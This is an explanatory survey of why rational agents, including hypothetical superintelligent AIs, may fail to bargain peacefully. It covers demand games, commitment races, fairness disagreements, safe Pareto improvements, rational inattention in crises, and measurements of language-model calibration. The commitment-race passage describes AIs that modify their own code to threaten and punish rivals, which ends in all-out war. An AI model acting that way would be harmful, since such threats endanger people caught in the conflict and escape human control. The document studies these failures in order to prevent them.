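A and B each write down a demand for 0.4 or 0.6 of a prize. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each side gets what it asked for, and anything left over goes to waste. If both ask for 0.6, they fight and get nothing.

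A side that asks for 0.4 gets it whatever the other does, but a side that asks for 0.6 gets it only if the other asks for 0.4. If A thinks B will ask for 0.4 with probability q, asking for 0.6 gets A an average of 0.6q, so A should do so when q is above two thirds.

This game has three Nash equilibria, or pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. In the first, A asks for 0.6 and B for 0.4, and in the second they swap demands. In the third, each side chooses at random, asking for 0.4 two thirds of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which makes both demands equally good for the other side. They both ask for 0.6 in one dispute out of nine, which leads to a fight. Each side expects 0.4, so together they lose a fifth of the prize on average, partly through fights and partly because both sometimes ask for only 0.4.

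In this game, a fight destroys the whole prize. If a war with even odds instead costs each side a share c of the prize, it is worth 0.5 − c to each. Asking for 0.6 is then better than asking for 0.4 when the probability q that the other side asks for 0.4 is above (c − 0.1)/(c + 0.1).

| Cost of war to each side, as a share of the prize | Confidence that the other will ask for 0.4 needed to justify asking for 0.6 | Chance of war when both choose at random |
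|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 44% |

The smaller the losses from war, the less confidence a side needs to risk it and the more often war happens. Allowing a demand of 0.5 would add a third way to share the whole prize, since any two demands that add up to 1 are best replies to each other. An even split stands out in this game, but it may not when the two sides want different things.

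### What rationality leaves open

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, asked what players can conclude from common knowledge of rationality alone. They called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief allows only strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on. A demand of 0.6 meets this test for either player. A can ask for 0.6 because it expects B to ask for 0.4, which B would do if it expected A to ask for 0.6. B can reason the same way about A. If both reason this way, they both ask for 0.6 and fight, although each had a coherent account of what the other would do.

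Pearce also criticized the idea that a player can deduce the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's position. This works only if the other player has a single rational choice. He was interested in unprecedented situations, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, where the players can't rely on tradition to know what to expect.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else the players must know. If each is rational and knows what the other will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium almost by definition, and in the demand game they would always settle. The main theorem for two players assumes less. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures (the probabilities each gives to the other's choices), then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. None of this has to be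 common knowledge. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures.

To see why, suppose A thinks that B might ask for 0.6. A knows B's conjecture about A and knows that B is rational, so 0.6 must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same holds for every choice that either side considers possible. So A and B cannot know each other's conjectures and both be certain that the other will ask for 0.4, because A would then realize that B would ask for 0.6.

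Even this much knowledge does not guarantee a settlement. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about a definite choice the other has made, so neither player has to randomize. A and B may each think there is a two-thirds chance that the other has chosen to ask for 0.4, and each may know the other's estimate. All the conditions of the theorem then hold, yet both may have decided to ask for 0.6.

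### Wrong guesses and misperception

The agents in the mixed equilibrium are calibrated. Each expects the other to ask for 0.4 in two thirds of disputes, and over many disputes the other does. When they fight, each thought the other would probably give way, but the other did not. Neither used its evidence badly, so the fight is not a case of misperception. Such fights count against the strong claim but not against the narrow one.

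Suppose instead that A and B each think the other will give way with probability 80%. Both ask for 0.6, and if all agents think like this, none of them ever gives way. Their beliefs are badly calibrated, but whether they have misperceived depends on their evidence. An agent that has never seen its rival bargain for high stakes has to extrapolate from smaller disputes, and the rival may have changed its opinions since then. The agent's evidence may support 80% as well as 50%, in which case its belief is mistaken but not badly reasoned.

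Experience would change this. Suppose an agent's 80% estimate that a rival will ask for 0.4 is as firm as if it had watched eight rivals ask for 0.4 and two ask for 0.6. After three more rivals ask for 0.6, its estimate falls to 8/13, or 62%, and it should lower its demand. An agent that still counted on rivals to give way after dozens of refusals would be misusing its evidence. But in this example an agent learns to lower its demand only after three fights, and two superintelligences may not survive that many.

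Failures of this kind, in which informed agents make incompatible demands, are the miscoordination that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni added to Fearon's list.

### Racing to commit

An agent can prevent incompatible demands by making a binding commitment before the other chooses. If A visibly locks in a demand for 0.6, B does best to ask for 0.4. But B could do the same to A, so both have a reason to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

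Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten a rival that might give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. It therefore gains by committing before it learns of the rival's commitment. It would also gain by thinking longer before it commits, since it might find a better commitment or foresee a clash, but the race to commit first cuts that thinking short. The race leaves all the agents worse off, although each has good reason to hurry.

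In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both well-known rules for fair division. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose that A can use the whole prize, that B has no use for more than half of it, and that a fight would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution is then an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of the prize and B one third, which is two thirds of what B can use. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky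 solution and insists on two thirds, while B follows the Nash solution and insists on half, each thinks it is only defending itself, but their demands exceed the prize by a sixth.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race may push them to commit before they are wise enough to foresee it. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, and that costly fights happen among humans, especially when they answer to no higher authority. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but thinks it deserves much more thought because the stakes are high.

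### Disagreement about fairness

Agents can also clash over fairness without a race. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. In one of their games, each side chooses B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first side gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2.

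Principles of fairness disagree about this game. Maximizing the total favours B, which yields 5 rather than 4. Helping whichever side does worse favours S. Maximizing the product favours tossing a fair coin, which gives the sides 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 instead of 4. If B gave the sides 3 and 2 and S gave them 2 and 3, every impartial principle would accept the coin toss. Every impartial principle would also favour payoffs of 15 and 10 over payoffs of 1 and 11. The principles disagree when the game is lopsided and more than one outcome is reasonable.

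Stastny and colleagues tested learning methods designed to produce cooperation. One method trains an agent to follow a chosen principle and to punish a partner that departs from it. If two such agents follow different principles, each can mistake the other's fair play for cheating. The agents failed to cooperate in lopsided games, even though they knew each other's rewards. Agents that could switch between several principles did much better. But accepting more principles reduces clashes at the risk of encouraging others to insist on the one that suits them best. Stastny and colleagues treat this as a basic trade-off that flexibility cannot remove.

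### Shared expectations, talk and conditional promises

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons outside the payoffs. If two people can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100. Focal points work only if both people notice the same things.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models on questions earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to match an unseen partner's answer, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. Models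 from the same family also matched one another more often.

In two open-weight models with adjustable reasoning effort, more reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a randomly ordered list. The game was cooperative, and a much more capable system might notice that the order was random. But the result does not support the idea that agents find the same focal point just by thinking harder. Models may also differ by provider and generation, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reported. Its tests included a game that gave the two players 10 and 7 for agreeing on one option, 7 and 10 for agreeing on the other, and nothing for a mismatch.

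Talking before the game helps when both sides want the same thing, as when they only need to match numbers. In the demand game, a threat to ask for 0.6 carries as little information as the bluffs that Fearon described. Talk can still let the two sides agree to toss a coin that both can see, with the winner taking 0.6 and the loser 0.4, so that each expects 0.5. But a side that gives the other a 90% chance of yielding expects 0.54 from asking for 0.6. A side prefers the coin only if it puts that chance below five sixths. Two sides that are both more confident than this will refuse the coin, and neither can prove that the other is overconfident.

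If agents can read each other's programs, a program could offer to cooperate only with programs that make the same offer. Results known as folk theorems show that such promises make many peaceful outcomes possible, but the players must still settle on one of them, as with DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosures.

B might avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. However, A gains by including a rule that demands more from anyone who looked first, because someone who looked will probably give way. B then gets 0.4 by looking, or 0.6 by committing blindly if A gives way. Committing blindly is better when B thinks A will give way with probability above two thirds, the same threshold as before. If both reason like this, neither looks. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post about agents with no private information and fully credible commitments, therefore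 lets the agents decide when to commit and what to learn about each other first, without assuming that they reach an equilibrium.

### Improvements that need no agreed forecast

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. The players change the game so that both do at least as well as in the original game, however they would have played it. They can accept the change without agreeing on a settlement or on who would have won.

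*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede, since swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff, but conceding yields the largest total payoff. The players therefore bind themselves to play with notes as tokens. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their notes together. The notes determine what the players must do in the real game and who must pay whom.

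| What the notes say | Payoffs if they had played Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", for instance, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of its 8. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have exactly the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. A player who expected to win by daring can still expect to win, but a collision does much less harm.

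This requires that the players can make binding commitments jointly and transfer value, never choose an option that is always worse than another, and play two games with the same structure in the same way. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, the commitments need only be verifiable afterwards, but deciding whether a safe improvement exists can then be computationally hard.

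The method cannot improve the demand game without outside help. When the demands are 0.6 and 0.4, the sides already share the whole prize, so no change can make one better off without harming the other. Those payoffs must therefore stay the same, and keeping the game's structure then requires leaving the payoffs for a fight unchanged too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around such limits by bringing in an outside party who bets on how the token game turns out. In the demand game, an outsider could take the whole prize and pay each side 1.25 times what its token demand would have earned. The outsider pays 1 in total if both ask for 0.4, 1.25 if only one does, and nothing if both ask for 0.6. If the sides play the mixed equilibrium, these payments average 1, so the outsider breaks even, and each side expects 0.5 instead of 0.4. This works only if the outsider forecasts the play well and both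 sides trust it to pay. If two superintelligences control most of the world's resources, there might be nobody able to fill this role.

Agents could also keep the original game and change what happens after a clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe programs that renegotiate. If two programs would otherwise fight, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt that outcome if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the demand game, this would guarantee each side 0.4 after a clash.

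But a side that no longer fears a fight may demand more. If both sides raised their demands to 0.9, each would get only 0.1 by giving in, and the guarantee would fall to that amount. Each side would therefore want some assurance that the other had not raised its demand because renegotiation was possible.

### Whether a superintelligence would need teaching

Some people who work on AI safety expect a superintelligence to find the best mathematics of bargaining without human help. Under the policy they have in mind, if B demands 0.6 and A thinks half is fair, A accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. B then expects slightly less than 0.5, so it gains nothing by demanding more, and an unfair demand does not always lead to a fight.

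The policy deters B only if B expects A to follow it. If B has already committed to demanding 0.6 because it believed A would yield, they fight about one time in six. A and B must also agree on what is fair. If A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky division from the earlier example and B thinks A deserves only half, B will refuse at least one time in four.

Copies of one system have an advantage, because each can take its own choice as a guide to the other's. If two copies have to randomize separately in the demand game, they do best by each asking for 0.4 five times in six, and they then fight in one of every 36 disputes on average. Capable agents that differ in design or experience can't rely on their own choices as a guide in this way.

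*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the claim that measured penalties would keep slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster. A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives an example of such a rule. Each side commits to taking 51% and destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both sides end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the prize rather than all of it. If both had committed to 60% under the same rule, each would end up with only 20%. Limiting the losses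 also requires both sides to have adopted a rule this mild before they meet.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives two reasons for doubting that capability is enough to prevent failed bargains. An early AI could become powerful without being good at avoiding them, since it might not need that skill to gain power. Even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors, or different ways of reasoning with limited computing power, and so could still make incompatible demands.

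If superintelligences descend from present language models, they may also bargain by habits learned in training, at least until they reflect on those habits. A system trained mainly to find its partners' weaknesses might approach a rival differently from one trained to look for gains from trade. Developers could therefore prevent clashes by training enough systems, or the most prominent ones, to follow the same bargaining solution, which could become a focal point for later systems. The choice of solution would favour some parties over others, and the developers would have to agree on it before they trained the systems that mattered.

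Safe Pareto improvements avoid the need to choose a solution, but an AI could rule them out by committing too early or too rigidly. DiGiovanni's 2026 guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes how researchers could test current models for reasoning that would rule out these improvements. The project is at an early stage, and the guide gives only a rough idea of which answers would be clear mistakes.

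## Game models of limited attention

In the demand game, each agent knew everything about the other except what it would choose. Agents in a crisis usually know much less, partly because they decide how much effort to put into finding out. An agent that decides this sensibly stops investigating before it is certain, so it will sometimes start a war that further study would have prevented.

### Paying to reduce uncertainty

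Rational inattention is economists' term for choosing how much to learn when learning uses resources. Christopher Sims introduced the theory in 1998 and 2003. *Rational Inattention*, by Mackowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt, describes agents who cannot process all the available information but can choose which pieces to attend to.

Such an agent maximizes its expected payoff after a deduction of λ for each unit of information it acquires. Information is the reduction in its uncertainty, measured as entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over the probabilities p of all the possibilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An agent that thinks an opponent has a 30% chance of fighting has 0.61 nats of uncertainty, so the deduction for becoming completely certain would be 0.61λ. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify this measure by imagining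 an agent whose deduction is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions it asks.

They proved that if option i would in fact pay vᵢ, the agent chooses it with probability

Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / (P₁ e^(v₁/λ) + … + Pₙ e^(vₙ/λ)).

Here Pᵢ is how often the agent chooses option i across all the situations it thinks possible. An option that looks good in advance has a large Pᵢ, and the exponentials shift the choice towards options that are good in the actual situation. This shift is stronger when information is easier to get, that is, when λ is smaller. The agent always picks the best option when λ is 0 and relies on its initial beliefs alone when λ is very large.

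Some Pᵢ may be zero, in which case the agent never chooses option i, however good it would have been. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls the remaining options the agent's consideration set. In a crisis, an agent might leave out of this set the settlement that would have prevented the war.

### A crisis with a price on information

A is deciding whether to push B for a concession. B will yield with probability 0.7 and fight with probability 0.3. A gets 1 if it pushes and B yields, −3 if it pushes and B fights, and 0 if it holds back, so pushing is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance of a fight is below 25%. Without further information A would hold back, but it can investigate first.

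If A pushes in a share q of all such crises, the rule gives the chance that it pushes a B that would fight as

q e^(−3/λ) / (q e^(−3/λ) + 1 − q).

For a B that would yield, 1/λ replaces −3/λ. The two chances must average to q, which gives

q = 0.7/(1 − e^(−3/λ)) − 0.3/(e^(1/λ) − 1)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1.

| Price per nat | A pushes a B that would yield | A pushes a B that would fight | Crises that end in war | A's estimate of a fight when it pushes |
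|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 43% | 16% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 1 | 78% | 6% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.2% |

A's beliefs are calibrated throughout. At a price of 3, A pushes when its investigation has lowered its estimate of the chance of a fight to 14%, and B fights in 14% of those cases.

A could avoid these wars by investigating until it was certain, but it gains more by leaving some doubt. At a price of 1, certainty costs 0.61 and lets A collect 0.70 on average, a net gain of 0.09. The best investigation costs 0.25 and brings in 0.49, a net gain of 0.24. The last doubts cost the most to remove, so A stops short of certainty at every positive price.

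Matějka and McKay acknowledge that this depends on how the model reduces A's payoff for gathering information. If A could learn the whole answer for a fixed deduction of 0.5, it would do so and never push B into a war.

A lower price of information can make war more likely. Above a price of about 7.8, A doesn't investigate and never pushes, so there is no war. As the price falls below that, the risk of war rises to a peak of about 4.9% at a price near 2.9, then declines. But if B would fight with probability 0.2, A would always push without information, and 20% of crises would end in war. In that case the risk falls as soon as A starts to investigate, to 11% at a price of 3 and 2% at a price of 1.

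### Whether not looking counts as misperception

If A pushes at an estimate of 14% and B fights, A did not misperceive, because its evidence supported that estimate. Like a war that follows a calibrated bargainer's high demand, this war counts against the strong claim but not the narrow one. The economist Christopher Blattman makes a similar point in Thought Economics' *Uncertainty creates a strategic incentive for a rational man*, saying that people who go to war under uncertainty may wish they had better information and still realise that "they've made the optimal choice".

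A fact that A has but has not examined, such as one in a stored but unread report, is harder to classify. If A's evidence includes everything it stores, A misperceives whenever an unread file would have corrected it, and the narrow claim fails for any agent with more data than it has time to read. If A's evidence includes only what it has processed, inattention can never cause misperception, even when A neglects an obviously important report. It seems better to ask whether A had good reason to leave the report unread. If A knew that a short report would probably settle the matter and still ignored it, A misjudged the value of reading it, and a war that followed would be due to bad reasoning.

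Someone may also avoid a fact because it would be unwelcome. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva suggests that the Bush administration may have chosen not to consider the costs of governing Iraq after the 2003 invasion, because a realistic estimate would have weakened the case for war. Rational inattention does not cover this, because an agent facing a decision like A's never refuses free information, which it can ignore. A government that refuses free information is either biased or trying to persuade someone else, and a government with factions to persuade is not the single actor in Fearon's model.

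A rational agent can have a reason to refuse free information when a rival responds to what the agent knows, as in a race to commit.

### Learning about one's own strength

*An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) also applies the entropy cost to games in which each player has its own information cost. In 2020, Doron Ravid applied rational inattention to ultimatum bargaining over trade, where one side makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Philip Arena and Scott Wolford had already studied intelligence gathering together with arming and war in 2012.

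In the crisis above, A pays to learn about B. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) instead lets B pay a fixed fee to learn its own strength before A makes a final offer. A cannot see whether B has paid or what it has learned. Real states learn about their own strength through exercises and weapons tests. One purpose of Russia's Zapad 1999 exercises was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

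For example, suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and war would cost A 0.1 of the stakes. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2 of the stakes, and B must spend resources to learn it. The formulas from Gibilisco and colleagues then give these results.

| B's fee for learning | Chance that B learns | Share A offers B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
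| 0.02 | 72% | 0.41 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 0.44 | 28% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.45 | 25% |

When the fee is 0.03, A knows that B will not pay it. A offers 0.40, which is what an ignorant B expects from war, and B accepts. Learning is most valuable to B at this offer. Half the time, B would learn that war is worth more to it than 0.40, by 0.05 on average, so learning is worth 0.025. If the fee is below 0.025, it is no longer certain that B will stay ignorant.

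If A knew that B had paid, it would offer 0.45 to reduce the risk of refusal. Learning would then be worth only about 0.006 to B. If the fee is between the two values of learning, B learns only some of the time and A's offer lies between the two offers. A lower fee makes B more likely to learn but also raises A's offer, and the second effect is larger, so the chance of war falls. Even free learning leaves it at 25%, because B then knows its cost and A does not. If A could learn B's cost for free, it could offer exactly enough to avoid war.

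Ignorance can also cause war in this model. If B's possible strength varies by more than twice the two sides' combined costs of war, A makes a lower offer when it thinks B has learned its own strength. If B has not learned its strength, it will refuse this offer, although it might have accepted if it had found out that it was weak. Gibilisco and colleagues find that greater uncertainty can make war less likely for this reason, but not when the uncertainty is entirely about who would win.

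*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) reaches a more favourable result about self-knowledge. Two sides escalate a confrontation until one concedes or an accident causes a disaster. The side that concedes gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its benefit from prevailing, and both get nothing in a disaster. Neither side buys information, but each starts with a private estimate of its own benefit, and the accuracy of that estimate can vary.

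If the benefits average 1 and neither side knows more than that, the model gives a two-thirds chance that someone concedes in time. If each side knows its own benefit exactly, and this is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance rises to 79%. A side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner. One concession ends the confrontation, so it matters less that the other side may have learned it has more to gain and be ready to hold out longer.

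Better information for only one side also helps if the two start as equals and the improvement is small enough, but it can make disaster more likely if they start unequal. Neither side can make offers in this model, which explains much of the difference from *Learning When to Fight*. There, A can keep the peace by making an ignorant B a good enough offer, whereas here the two sides need some reason for one of them to give way first.

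### Keeping a rival guessing

An agent can also make information about itself harder to get. Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) studies two states that begin with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. It shows that each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about its capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

For example, suppose B can secretly arm at a cost of 0.1 of the stakes, which raises the value of war to B from 0.3 to 0.5. If A expects B to be armed, A offers 0.5, and B does better to stay unarmed and take the offer. If A expects B to be unarmed, A offers 0.3, and B does better to arm and fight, which leaves it 0.4 after the cost of the weapons. In both cases, B gains by doing the opposite of what A expects.

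If war against an armed B is worth 0.3 to A, then in equilibrium B arms half the time and A makes the low offer half the time. They fight when an armed B receives the low offer, which happens in a quarter of all disputes. Both sides have correct probabilities, and B's own choice created the secret that causes the war. If A could see B's arsenal, it would offer an armed B 0.5 and there would be no war.

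*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) models a state that can pay for a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and a rival that can strike before the investment takes effect. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of a strike deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and present its rival with the finished product. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists. It can therefore attack a state that was building nothing, even though it used its evidence correctly. This war involves a commitment problem as well as missing information.

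### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent can probably read and analyse a given body of evidence with less effort, which lowers λ. This supports the narrow claim, because the agent then has little reason to leave an important fact unexamined. Once λ is fairly low, lowering it further also makes mistaken wars like A's rarer. In the crisis above, war follows in 4.9% of cases when λ is 3 and in about one case in five million when λ is 0.2.

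Capable agents might also face more crises. Lowering the price of information from 3 to 0.5 reduces the risk of war per crisis 35-fold, so 35 times as many crises would produce as many wars as before. At a price of 0.2, it would take more than 200,000 times as many. More crises would therefore cancel the benefit only if the price stays moderately high.

Complexity could matter more. Suppose B has M equally likely plans, and A gets 1 for preparing against the right one and 0 otherwise. A's chance of choosing correctly is e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + M − 1), where λ is the payoff A gives up per unit of information. When λ is 0.1, A is almost always right if there are two plans, but it is wrong 4% of the time if there are a thousand and 98% of the time if there are a million. To be as accurate with a million plans as with two, A would need to reduce λ to about 0.04. That is a modest reduction for 500,000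 times as many plans, but A would have to achieve it while B was getting better at inventing plans.

The effort needed to learn something also depends on the subject. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that learning which option is better may take little effort when the information is clearly organized. A rival has reason to make information about itself hard to interpret. If two agents improve together, each may find physics and logistics much easier to study but the other agent as hard to understand as before.

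Higher stakes can lower or raise the risk of war. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect as dividing the price of information by it. If A stood to gain 2 or lose 6 at a price of 1, the risk would fall from 1.8% to 0.14%, because A would investigate more carefully. But if only the prize doubled, the risk would rise to 3%. Similarly, in Sorokin and Winter's model, raising only the average benefit of prevailing from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of a timely concession from 79% to 69%, even when each side knows its own benefit exactly.

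All these calculations assume that A starts with the right probability. An agent that underestimates its uncertainty gathers too little information. If A thought that B would fight with probability 0.1 when the true probability was 0.3, then at a price of 3 it would push every time without looking, and 30% of crises would end in war instead of 4.9%. The share would be 8.5% instead of 1.8% at a price of 1, and 0.6% instead of 0.14% at a price of 0.5. If A's evidence supported 0.3 from the start, these extra wars would be due to misperception.

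## Measurements of calibration across model size and post-training

The examples so far assign each agent a probability. Researchers can check the probabilities of real AI systems when they know the right answers, and they have done this most often with language models. People who expect very capable agents to be calibrated tend to assume that capability makes calibration possible, that training produces it, and that a system acts on the probabilities it states. The evidence differs for each assumption.

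### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. A graph of the two is called a reliability curve, and perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

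where n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 right, and it is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Its confidence is ten points too high in both bins, so its ECE is 0.10. If it had given 68% for every answer, its ECE would be 0, because it got 68 right, but its confidence would not distinguish the answers more likely to be right from the others.

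The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.206, and the model that always gives 68% confidence scores 0.218. Correcting the overconfident model's confidence figures to 80% and 50% would lower its score to 0.196.

Researchers can get probabilities from a language model by reading off those it gives to A, B, C and D as the next word after a multiple-choice question. They can also ask it to state its confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

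Measured calibration depends heavily on how researchers obtain a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). When they asked the model whether an answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03. The ECE was 0.17 when they asked for a percentage, and 0.27 when they asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

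### Early findings on size

Early studies found opposite effects of size on calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence matched its accuracy. The newer one was right more often but far too confident, and making networks deeper or wider generally increased their ECE. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. On most of their datasets, they could largely correct the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which rescales the network's outputs by a single number.

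Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found the reverse for language models. Calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size across four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, but got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above". *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported a similar improvement between generations. Answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

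OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on exam questions after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It was much less calibrated after post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually with human ratings or rewards.

### Why models that only predict text are calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which have had only pre-training, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less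 accurate ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the pre-training loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the text that came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident in some of its answers but right about only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and they expect training to make such easy improvements. For this to work, the model must be able to predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of image classifiers to developers who keep training for accuracy after the loss on new examples has begun to rise.

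*BaseCal* (2026) reports that larger base models are better calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues had found. The disagreement may come from how calibration was measured, since Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier studies found the improvement using answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

Calibration on longer texts improves only slowly with model size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model's uncertainty about the text it writes matches its loss when predicting human text. For stories, the calibration error shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. For solutions to programming problems, the power was −0.33, so halving the error would take a model about eight times as large.

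### What post-training changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They reported the ECE of the probabilities each model gave to the four options, and the ECE of the percentages each model stated when shown the options one at a time.

| Model and number of parameters | ECE of answer probabilities before post-training | ECE of answer probabilities after post-training | ECE of stated percentages after post-training |
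|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

Post-training made the models about five percentage points more accurate on average, but it raised the average ECE of their answer probabilities from 0.06 to 0.22. This increase was smaller for the larger model in each family. Size made much less difference to the calibration of the models' stated percentages, which was poor even before post-training. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that states high confidence in whatever option it sees gets a very high ECE.

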